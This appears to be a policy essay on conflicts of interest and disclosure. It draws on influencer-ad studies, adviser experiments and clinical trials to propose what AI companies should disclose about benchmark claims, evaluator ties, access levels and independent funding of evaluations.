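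The data end before ChatGPT's release, so they contain no direct evidence about AI companies, although many of those are young brands with large followings. HypeAuditor counted 141 labelled ChatGPT posts on Instagram in August 2026. If OpenAI's creators disclosed as rarely as the Twitter brands did, there would have been between 640 and 3,400 unlabelled ones. OpenAI probably supervises its creators better than that because it is already fighting lawsuits, but this can't be confirmed from the labelled count.

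Disclosure rates also vary between countries. *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (2024) studied 400 influencers in Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States and found that their disclosure habits differed with national law. A German study cited by Ershov and colleagues put the undisclosed share at 40% to 60%, which is still high but far below the Twitter figure.

### What happened when Germany enforced its rules

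In October 2016 Germany's state media authorities announced that existing advertising law applied to social media. Courts began fining influencers the next year, and one fitness YouTuber had to pay more than €10,000. Spain did nothing comparable, so *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media* (Ershov and Mitchell, 2025) uses Spanish influencers to estimate what German ones would have done without the crackdown. It matches about 600 influencers in each country by subject, audience response and posting habits, and compares how the two groups changed. Anything that affected Instagram in both countries, such as its growing popularity, should cancel out.

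Disclosure labels became much more common in Germany, but the amount of sponsored content also rose by 12%, and followers liked and commented less. The remaining unlabelled posts became less trustworthy, because the proportion that were probably advertisements rose by 10%, according to Rotman Insights Hub's *When ad transparency backfires*, an article based on an interview with Matthew Mitchell.

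Mitchell guesses that advertisers bought more posts because each one drew less attention. Ershov and Mitchell model another mechanism in their 2021 draft. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of an influencer's 100 posts are advertisements and none is labeled. A follower who knows this will treat every post as 70% likely to be sincere. If a new rule leads the influencer to label 15 of the advertisements, 70 of the 85 unlabeled posts are sincere, so each is 82% likely to be sincere. The 15 hidden advertisements become more believable, and the reward for hiding an advertisement rises.

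The 12% is less certain than the direction of the change. The draft's programs for classifying posts scored between 62% and 70% on an accuracy measure where guessing would score 50%. They were also trained to recognise advertising from labelled German posts, and some influencers may have labelled unpaid posts out of fear. One German court held for a time that an influencer who had ever used an account commercially must label everything on it. But sponsored content increased under every classification method the researchers tried.

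Mitchell would replace blanket rules with a system that brands could choose to join. Members would accept fines for unlabelled posts, and everyone else would have to declare that they had not joined. Nobody has tested this in practice.

### Do labels change what audiences think?

Many people need the label to recognise an advertisement. Ershov, He and Seiler showed active Twitter users real sponsored posts with the disclosure removed, and 34% did not realise that the posts were sponsored. Advertisements that were originally labelled are probably more obvious than undisclosed ones, so people may miss undisclosed ones more often.

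It is less clear that labels make people trust a post less. Some of the studies Ershov and colleagues cite found that labels made influencers seem less trustworthy or lose followers, while others found that labelled posts drew more engagement. In a field experiment by Sahni and Nair, clearer labels on restaurant advertisements increased customers' response, perhaps because people took the spending as a sign of a good restaurant. The trade publication MediaCat UK reports that a 2025 analysis combining many studies found no significant direct effect of sponsorship labels on marketing results. A spokesperson for HypeAuditor and another organisation suggested to MediaCat that viewers see a label as a sign of credibility. HypeAuditor sells data to advertisers, who have an interest in this being true.

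An average effect near zero could mean that some people become more sceptical and others less, or that viewers notice the label and don't mind, which is reasonable for a lipstick they can return. Labelling is harder to make effective for a claim about an AI model's accuracy, because viewers have to decide how much of the claim to believe.

### Advisers who admitted a conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether people can make that kind of adjustment. Cain's dissertation of the same main title describes the experiment in detail. It involved 147 students and six jars of coins worth between $10 and $27, with an average of $18.16. Students acting as advisers could examine each jar closely. The others, the guessers, saw it for about ten seconds from a metre away and received one adviser's written suggestion before guessing its value. Guessers always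 earned more for accurate guesses. The researchers varied how they paid the advisers and whether the guessers knew how the advisers were paid.

| | Adviser earns more if the guess is accurate | Adviser earns more if the guess is high, and the guesser doesn't know | Adviser earns more if the guess is high, and the guesser knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
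| Average size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest inflated their advice by another $4 when the guessers knew about the conflict. The guessers became more sceptical, and their guesses moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but this was too little to make up for the extra exaggeration. Their average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly right because guesses that were much too high balanced others that were much too low. The individual errors were larger than when the conflict was secret.

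Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, studied two reasons why advisers may exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers who expect the listener to discount their advice may inflate it to compensate. They may also feel that exaggerating is acceptable because the listener has been warned, which the researchers call *moral licensing*.

Biased advice is hard to discount even when people know which way it is biased. In another experiment Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States and were given suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low. Some students read a warning that said which way the person making the suggestion was trying to push their answers. Their answers still followed the suggestions, and the warnings had no significant effect.

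The coin-jar experiment was flawed because students tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Cain and his colleagues ran a second experiment with 261 people, in which guessers estimated the sale prices of four real houses in Pittsburgh, working with the same adviser on all four. Advisers who disclosed a conflict had to write the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for an average of about $190,000. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137 on average, and those who disclosed it suggested $255,394.

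A later direct replication of the house-price study again found that disclosure made the advice more biased. It found little or no effect on how far guessers discounted the advice or how accurate their guesses were, but the two studies together suggest that disclosure left guessers with less money. The effect on advisers is therefore better supported than the effect on the people they advise, which is small enough to appear in some studies and not in others. In the coin experiment, too, the drop in the guessers' earnings fell just short of statistical significance.

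In six experiments reported in *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after learning of the adviser's financial interest, but sometimes felt more pressure to follow the advice because refusing would openly deny the adviser the money. This pressure seems more likely in a doctor's office than on Instagram, where the influencer will never know who ignored the recommendation.

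### When disclosure improves advice

Other experiments have found that disclosure improves advice. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) lists three, including *Conflicts of Interest* (Church and Kuang, 2009), which added sanctions to the basic set-up. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure typically reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisers, who are used to hearing that the client comes first. When ordinary volunteers played the adviser, disclosure tended to reduce bias in medical advice but increase it in financial advice. Sah attributes these results to disclosure reminding people of whatever standard they think applies.

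Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt the favourable results. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas real advisers often believe their own biased advice. Cain has his original finding to defend, but the point applies well to AI, where many paid promoters also like the product. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had a reason to care about their reputations, and concluded that compulsory disclosure could still make matters worse. They also suggested that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

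The effect of disclosure can depend on whether advisers can refuse the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers helped strangers estimate how many dots in a large grid were filled in. When advisers had no choice about their pay, disclosure backfired as before, and the average overstatement rose from 29 dots to 92. In another experiment, advisers could choose between payment for an accurate estimate and a larger payment for a high one. Knowing they would have to disclose their choice reduced the share who chose the larger payment from 63% to 33%. The average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of people who ended up with a correct estimate rose from 14% to 35%.

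The disclosure helped mainly by leading advisers to turn down the money. Influencers can also refuse a sponsor, as Jack Lepiarz did, so a rule that they must name the sponsor could lead them to do the same. The rule would have to be properly enforced, though, since an influencer who expects to get away with an unlabelled post has little reason to refuse. A vendor can't refuse its own conflict of interest, because it will always profit from a good score on its own model, so it is more like the advisers who had no choice.

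### Drug companies and the trials they pay for

Medicine has much longer experience with disclosing funding. Most clinical trial reports now declare who funded them, so researchers can compare trials with and without industry money. A 2012 review by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, combined 48 earlier studies. It found that industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. If half of independent trials favour a treatment, about two-thirds of industry-funded trials would. Cochrane's 2017 update covered 75 studies and more than 8,000 trials and reached the same or similar results, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

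The ratio doesn't prove that money distorted the trials, because companies may fund the drugs most likely to work, which would make some of the difference real. The pattern is also less consistent in individual fields. Of 11 studies of surgery, five found a link between sponsorship and positive results and six did not.

Industry-funded trials did no worse than the others on the usual checks for risk of bias. One possible explanation for their better results was that their conclusions went further than the data justified. A sponsor can also follow good procedure and still gain an advantage by choosing which drug to compare its own with, at what dose, and which trials to run. Declaring the funding lets doctors know that an interested party made these choices, but it does not undo them. AI vendors have similar freedom when they choose benchmarks, settings and competitors.

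### Heart trials before and after registration

A company or a scientist can gain a good deal just by choosing what to report. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.975²⁰ = 40%

The researcher can then write a paper about that outcome. Real outcomes are usually related, which lowers the figure, but the method still works. Preregistration prevents this by requiring researchers to name the main outcome publicly before they know the results.

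Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. The table's row on illness and death comes from sorting the paper's published list of trials by what each one measured.

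| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Main outcome showed a benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| The same, only for trials that measured illness or death | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |

The drop is too large to be luck. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one, which is the most striking evidence that registration caused the drop. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after the trial, the success rate might have been close to the old 57%.

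But every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the study can't separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000. About 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so Kaplan and Irvin could rule out the explanation that newer drugs had to beat tougher alternatives. They acknowledge that approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, which may mean there were fewer good drugs to test. Ordinary care for heart patients had also improved, which left less room for a new drug to help. And many of the early successes were on measures such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to change than the number of deaths. The last row of the table suggests that this difference in outcomes accounts for only part of the fall.

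Another difficulty is that 18 of the 25 later trials started before 2000, so their researchers could not have registered them at the outset. They registered before publication instead, which limited what they could claim but was a weaker commitment than registering before the first patient enrolled.

Large trials often find no significant benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* analysed 120 very large trials across medicine, of which 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. The 8% for registered heart trials is lower still, and heart disease research may have been unusually unproductive in those years. Registration probably explains some of the fall, but these 55 trials can't show how much.

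Industry money doesn't explain the change either. Of the 25 later trials, 23 had some industry funding or free drugs, and 21 of those found no benefit. Scientists on public grants want positive results too, so a rule against choosing the outcome afterwards is useful whoever funds the trial.

### Naming the payer or removing the selection

The imaginary vendor Halden, which advertised 82% when its average over five tests was 72.4%, could respond to criticism by adding a line to the advertisement saying that it had paid for the test. Readers would then know that the figure might be too high, but they would have to guess by how much. Taking off three points would leave their estimate far too high, and taking off twenty would make it too low. The coin-jar guessers were in this position, and on average they did worse with the warning than without it.

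Halden could instead publish all five results. That would remove the large bias from picking the best test, so readers wouldn't have to guess at it or judge Halden's honesty. Some bias would remain, because the advertised test would still consist entirely of leases.

A similar choice arises when a company tests many versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishes only the best score. Disclosing that the company pays Arena gives readers no way to adjust that score. If the company also discloses that it tested 27 versions, a statistician can estimate that luck may have added about 10 points to a score with a standard error of 5. Publishing all 27 scores would be better still. Naming the payer is most useful when there are no other results to publish, as with an influencer's paid recommendation, where the payment may be the only fact that viewers lack.

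Preregistration is harder to carry over from medicine to AI. A large heart trial takes years and costs more than $500,000 a year, so no company can secretly run it 20 times and register the plan that worked. An AI vendor can run many benchmarks overnight and could register a prediction the next morning, already knowing the results. Preregistration therefore means much more if the vendor could not have run the test beforehand, for instance because an outside body holds the questions.

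Even where vendors could peek, a public register would still let outsiders see when a vendor announced a test and never reported the result. Sah and Loewenstein found signs that people behave differently when others can see that they have withheld information. In their last experiment, some advisers could choose whether to reveal how they were paid, but knew that the person they advised would find out if they chose not to. Only 23% of them took the deal that gave them a conflict of interest, compared with 39% of advisers who had no way to disclose and 16% of those who had to.

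## What should a company disclose when it makes a claim about a model?

Readers who learn only that somebody paid for a test cannot tell how far to discount the result. A company that makes a claim about a model should also give readers enough detail to correct or check the claim. The table lists seven disclosures that would provide most of this detail, with the evidence for each.

| What to disclose | Why readers need it |
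|---|---|
| Who paid for the test and who owns it | OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owned the problems, which few people knew when it announced o3's score |
| Who had the questions or answers beforehand | Training a small model on Arena's prompts doubled its win rate on similar prompts |
| How many versions and runs the company tried, with every score | Two identical Cohere models scored 17 points apart on Arena |
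| Settings, effort, harness and cost | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness |
| Whether customers can buy the tested model | o3 scored 25% in OpenAI's test, but the version on sale scored about 10% |
| Ties between the company and the evaluator | Industry-funded medical studies were 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome |
| Who paid for promotion, by name | Two Instagram videos about AI carried an "ad" label but did not name Build American AI |

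The evidence for disclosure is strongest for the model's version, the test settings and whether the tested model is the one on sale, because someone has measured how much each changes the score. It is weaker for ties to evaluators, because the best figures come from medicine, where companies may simply have tested better drugs. Nobody has measured whether naming Build American AI would have changed a viewer's mind.

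### Settings, versions and runs

Few published results include enough detail to repeat the test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected 101,955 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They checked for a few basic settings, such as the maximum answer length and the *temperature*, which controls how much a model's answers vary between attempts. They then grouped the results by model, benchmark and scoring method, and found at least one basic setting missing in 96.5% of the groups.

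In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. This comparison probably overstates the developers' secrecy, because the collection draws on testing software, copies of leaderboards and volunteers, and may lack details that a company put in a footnote, as OpenAI did for Astra.

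Outsiders also get few chances to catch a mistake. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases, though this threshold doesn't account for random variation.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, offers a sensible way to report settings. Testers sometimes have to adjust their prompts to get a model's best work, and the guide recommends that they document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It also recommends scoring every model's answers in the same way, but allows different prompts if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. By this standard,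 OpenAI's choice of harness for ARC-AGI-3 was legitimate, but the company should also have described the harness behind the rival score in its table.

Companies should also publish the uncertainty in a score, which takes only a little arithmetic to calculate. The AAIMES Network post *What information should AI evaluators share?* includes an example from Canada's AI safety institute. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% range for its true score runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

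The rule on versions needs a limit. A company may test hundreds of intermediate versions while it trains a model, and a list of every score would be useless to a buyer. For an outside leaderboard, the company should publish the score of every version it entered. For its own tests, it should report three things:

- how many times it ran the released model on the benchmark
- whether it used the benchmark to choose between versions
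- which other benchmarks it ran on the released model, including those it left out of the announcement

Outsiders could check that list more easily if the company published its plan before testing. No benchmark record in *Evaluation Cards* linked to such a plan. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that evaluators record a plan before they start, justify any change to it, and separate planned tests from those added later.

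Vendors can make most of these disclosures without exposing trade secrets, because they concern how somebody used a finished model, not how the company built it. ARC Prize published what both of its Astra runs cost without revealing anything about OpenAI's training methods. Some information deserves protection, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites details of computing power and training as examples of what the company cannot publish. A harness is harder to disclose because it may itself be a product. The vendor could keep the code private, describe the tools and memory that the harness provides, and publish the score from a standard harness beside the score from its own.

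These disclosures should take small vendors little work. A vendor that tested one version once only has to report that result and the settings it used. Companies that test more versions have more to report, but they also gain more from publishing only the best result. An outside audit is much more expensive, so it makes sense to exempt small companies from audits but not from these disclosures.

### Who saw the questions

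A company can disclose who had the test questions without publishing them, which would risk contamination. Canada's institute proposes keeping part of each test private. Testers can then compare a model's scores on the public and private parts, much as Epoch AI did with GPT-5.4. The institute warns that a small private part is not enough, because a company can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

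Some tests contain dangerous material, such as questions about making weapons or methods for getting past a model's safeguards. AAIMES Network guidance suggests different levels of detail for different readers. The developer gets the full findings so it can fix any problems, and trusted government bodies may see sensitive parts under controls. The public gets an account of how the testers built and checked the questions, perhaps with invented examples.

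This exception could become an excuse, since a company might call a result dangerous when it is only embarrassing. Limiting the permitted reasons for withholding information helps, and so does requiring companies to publish it once the reason expires. A vendor advertising a score for coding or office work would rarely have such a reason. Even governments have not settled what should be withheld. The network's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what evaluators should and should not share as a question its members have yet to resolve.

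### A company that ranked its competitors

The Iterate.ai paper that ranks other companies' AI systems comes closer to these norms than most launch announcements do. In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) tested the eleven systems on 128 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts, tools and databases. They disclose the funding and cost, and state that no vendor gave them free or discounted access. They also acknowledge that no vendor had a chance to reply before publication.

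The authors admit that their conflict of interest "cannot be mitigated by design". None of the eleven systems tested is an Iterate.ai product, but the authors don't present this as a remedy. The company built the test while working on its own systems, so the tasks may reflect its idea of what office work involves. An Iterate.ai employee also controlled the reserve questions, and the study used them all.

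Stenstrom and colleagues report how their choices affected the results. They counted technical failures in the main score, and disclosed that GPT-5.6 Luna would have come first instead if they had ignored those failures. Because they ran each system only once, they sorted the systems into groups instead of claiming an exact ranking. The top two were 0.97 points apart, with an uncertainty interval 6.4 points wide. They acknowledged that four of the seven parts of the test no longer separate the leading systems well.

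In their discarded runs, they tested one open model through three companies that host it for customers, and it scored 26, 62 and 68. The company behind the lowest score accepted at most four images per request, while some tasks needed thirteen. They ran each test only once, so chance may explain part of the gap, but a buyer who knew only the model's name could not have predicted it. A company that makes a claim about an open model should therefore disclose who hosted the tested model as well as its version.

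The paper does not name the host behind the score of 68 because the host's terms forbid benchmarking. It reports finding no explicit ban on publishing results like these in the public terms of the other providers it used. A company that wanted to be open about a test on a host that forbids benchmarking would have to break its contract or leave out a fact that readers need.

Because the paper is candid, buyers know to ask next whether their own work resembles these tasks and which hosting company they would use, but its candour cannot show that the ranking is right.

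### The o3 claim, rewritten

Under these norms, the text beside OpenAI's December 2024 chart of o3's FrontierMath score might have read as follows. The square brackets mark facts that outsiders still don't know.

> A pre-release version of o3 scored 25.2% on [number] FrontierMath problems over [number] runs. The best earlier score was 2.0%. This version is not on sale, and the one we release may score lower. We used [harness and effort setting], at a cost of about [amount] per problem. We paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, and we own the problems. We had the questions and answers before the test. We agreed not to train on them, and we [did / did not] use them to choose between versions of the model. We ran the test ourselves, and Epoch AI has not checked the result.

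OpenAI did not disclose how many problems its 25.2% score was based on, which makes the score harder to interpret. If the test used the early set of 180 problems, a single run could not have produced 25.2%, since 45 correct answers would be 25.0% and 46 would be 25.6%. OpenAI probably either averaged several runs or used a different number of problems, but an outsider cannot tell which. The number of problems also affects how precise the score is. A score of about 25% from a single run on 180 problems would have a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 32%.

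The rewritten claim is still impressive, because even 19% is far above 2%. It would have prepared customers for the lower score of the version on sale, and OpenAI's announcement would have been only somewhat less dramatic.

Few people will read a paragraph of conditions, but a short label under the chart would reach more people: "Unreleased model. OpenAI funded and owns this test and had the answers. Not independently checked." The full paragraph is for people who use the score in their work, such as journalists, competitors and investors. One careful reader can alert the others, as Forlini did about Astra's launch figures.

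*Evaluation Cards* takes a similar approach. Its website shows non-specialists a plain summary by default and lets researchers open the technical details. Where a setting is missing, the summary includes a note, for example that the prompting "is not documented". Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use or run evaluations, and one described the time saved as "huge". The researchers have not yet tested whether ordinary readers understand the summaries or make better decisions with them.

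### Ties between a company and its evaluator

Vendors increasingly answer doubts about their own tests by inviting outsiders in. Leading companies promised in September 2026 to let *embedded evaluators* work inside them with access like that of employees. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set out conditions that would make such work credible:

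- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
- Evaluators should disclose their conflicts of interest, keep full editorial control and publish their methods, findings and terms of access.
- Companies may redact only for a limited time, and only for reasons such as security, privacy or intellectual property.
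- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators over unflattering findings, and should give them the same access as highly privileged employees.

The letter also points to a standard called AEF-1. Under its recusal rule, people should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly hold its shares. *Key Institutional Considerations* endorses this rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* would add a waiting period for anyone who moves between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction.

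In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also agreed that evaluators should hold no equity in it. It named the consultancy Accenture as another evaluator, so readers would want to know what other business the two companies do together. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

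Evaluators can also have ties that don't involve fees. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations share staff, board members and funders. He argues that many of them grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that gives heavily to work on catastrophic risks from AI. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who heads the evaluation group Guidelight and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

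When evaluators with shared backgrounds agree, they may provide less independent confirmation than their number suggests, because they may look for the same dangers and overlook the same things. This does not show that any evaluation was wrong. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites a similar warning about an ideological "monoculture" among evaluators and company staff. As a remedy, the AI Evaluator Forum proposes that companies host several evaluators with different views and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should also disclose their main funders and their staff's recent employers.

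### How much the evaluator saw

A company can call a model "independently tested" whether outside testers spent an afternoon typing questions into it or months working inside the company. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information from the company |
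|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal |
| AL2 | Also see some of the model's internal signals | Substantial |
| AL3 | Examine its internal workings fully and retrain it for tests | Comprehensive |

A company should also disclose how long outside evaluators had to test the model. According to Charnock and colleagues, Britain's AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

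Companies worry that wider access will lead to leaks and take up their staff's time. The researchers answer that a company can let evaluators study a model through a controlled connection without handing it over, give them temporary accounts, and appoint one employee to coordinate the work. Other industries use similar measures. These measures should be enough for AL2, but at AL3 an evaluator could learn how to defeat a model's safeguards, so a leak would do more damage.

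*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes another scale, four AI Assurance Levels, based on how far an auditor has to take the company's word. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception by it. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all developers of advanced models and the next level up as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It describes the top two levels as unachievable for now.

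Either scale would make a short, useful label. "Tested by METR for eight weeks at AL3" is far more informative than "independently tested" and would take up little more room in an advertisement.

Most of these proposals cover only dangerous capabilities and safety practices, not the coding and reasoning scores companies use to sell models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, describes how its members use outsiders to confirm internal safety tests, try different methods or supply missing expertise. The Forum says this account describes current practice and is not a standard, and it explicitly excludes general performance tests. Yet *Evaluation Cards* found that developers were the only source of results for 15.1% of benchmarks for AI agents and 12.5% of general benchmarks, compared with 0.8% of safety benchmarks.

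### Letting vendors pay without letting them choose

A fixed fee still gives an evaluator a reason to be gentle. Suppose an evaluator charges $300,000 per assessment and hopes for three more from the same company. A harsh report that cut the chance of that work from 90% to 50% would cost the evaluator $360,000 in expected income, more than the fee for the report. No fee depends on the findings, so the arrangement would satisfy the ban on contingent pay.

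*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes breaking this link with a shared fund. Each leading company would contribute a fraction of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at then-current spending levels. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none came to depend on a single company.

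*Key Institutional Considerations* (November 2026) goes further and would make contributions compulsory. The process would work like this:

1. A law requires AI companies to pay fees into the fund, on a sliding scale.
2. A separate body decides which evaluators are qualified for which kinds of work.
3. Evaluators bid for an assessment by submitting a written test plan, and an independent committee chooses between them. The company can object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or without the right expertise, but it cannot pick one.
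4. The fund pays for completed stages of work, whether the findings are good or bad. Evaluators earn no bonus for finding more faults either.
5. The company receives the full report and can dispute it or fix the problems. The public receives a statement of what the evaluator tested, the result and its limits.

The proposal has precedents. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the government's review of their products, without deciding the outcome. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove posts, shows the weakness of a voluntary version. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta for further money.

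Even if a company could not choose its evaluator, it could withhold information the evaluator needs. The proposal would therefore send disputes over access to an arbitrator and count "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company could not pass by withholding documents. The proposal comes from people who work in AI evaluation and could benefit from such a fund, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend on who makes it.

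Money alone may not make evaluators independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams were at most partially independent when they designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access the tests relied on. If a fund paid evaluators' salaries but the vendor supplied free credits, the vendor would still have influence.

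The full system would be excessive for an ordinary coding score. A cheaper version could support a few leaderboards and testing groups, which would buy access to models as ordinary customers and publish every result. Vendors would lose some control over when results appear, but buyers would get comparisons that no single vendor had paid for.

### Naming the sponsor

A paid post should include the name of whoever paid for it, not only the word "ad". If an advocacy group paid, the group should also publish its main donors, because viewers learn very little from a name like Build American AI.

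Many viewers will ignore the label, and research has not found that labels reliably make people more sceptical. But a properly enforced rule may lead some influencers to refuse a sponsor they would be embarrassed to name, much as many advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's study turned down the biased payment.

Companies could also publish a list of the creators they pay, with dates and links to the posts. Few members of the public would read it, but researchers could use it to find unlabelled posts without guessing from their wording. The list would also reveal gifts and trips.

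### Who would check?

Someone besides the vendor can check most of the seven disclosures. A leaderboard's operator knows how many versions a vendor entered, a benchmark's owner knows who received the questions, and a marketing agency knows who paid for a post. Customers can test whether the model on sale matches the advertised one. But checking tests that a vendor designs and runs in private requires an auditor with access to the vendor's records.

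| Route | Who checks | What happens to a company that hides something | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Journalists, researchers and competitors | Embarrassment | The company can narrow its promise later |
| Contractual | Leaderboards, benchmark owners and large customers | It loses a ranking or a sale | The checker may depend on the company's money |
| Legal | Regulators and courts | Penalties or a court order | Slow, and limited by free-speech law |

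Voluntary disclosure is the quickest option to start, but also the easiest to abandon. Companies have some reason to cooperate, since full details make a claim more convincing. But those with the most to hide will disclose the least, and *Evaluation Cards* only shows readers what is missing, without grades or penalties. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. A regular schedule helps because outsiders would notice a missing report.

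Contracts can be stricter. Arena could refuse to list a model unless the company let it publish the scores of every version tested, and a benchmark's owner could attach similar terms to the use of its name. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI systems. A large bank or hospital could likewise refuse to consider a score reported without the settings used to obtain it. But contracts can also enforce secrecy, as Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI did, and a leaderboard operator that sells services to vendors may hesitate to impose terms they dislike. Imposing such terms would be easier if several leaderboards adopted them together.

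Legislation so far mostly concerns catastrophic risk or the evaluators. According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits covering catastrophic risks from 2028. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state certify evaluators but does not make companies use them. AI auditors there must register by 2029. A misleading coding score would still be a matter for the FTC.

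Voluntary disclosure norms could gradually acquire legal force without a new law, because the evidence the FTC expects behind an advertising claim depends partly on what experts in the field consider reasonable. If leaderboards and researchers come to treat these disclosures as normal practice, a company that cannot produce its settings or its full list of runs will find it harder to defend a claim.

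A law requiring companies to publish these facts would have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers who advertised "no recovery, no fee" terms to mention that losing clients might still owe costs. Governments may generally require advertisers to add factual, uncontroversial information that helps prevent deception, provided the burden is not excessive. Statements that the company paid for a test, or that the tested version is not on sale, should qualify.

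A rule that required companies to describe their models as dangerous, or to explain contested policies, would be at greater risk of being struck down. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

Paid posts about AI policy are the hardest case because political speech gets the strongest protection. Still, the Supreme Court upheld a requirement to name the sponsor of election broadcasts in *Citizens United* (2010), the same ruling that freed companies to spend money on elections, and it upheld disclosure by paid lobbyists in *United States v. Harriss* (1954). A disclosure rule for influencers paid to discuss a pending AI bill would fall between the two. It would have a better chance in court if it required only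 the sponsor's name and applied only to people who were paid.
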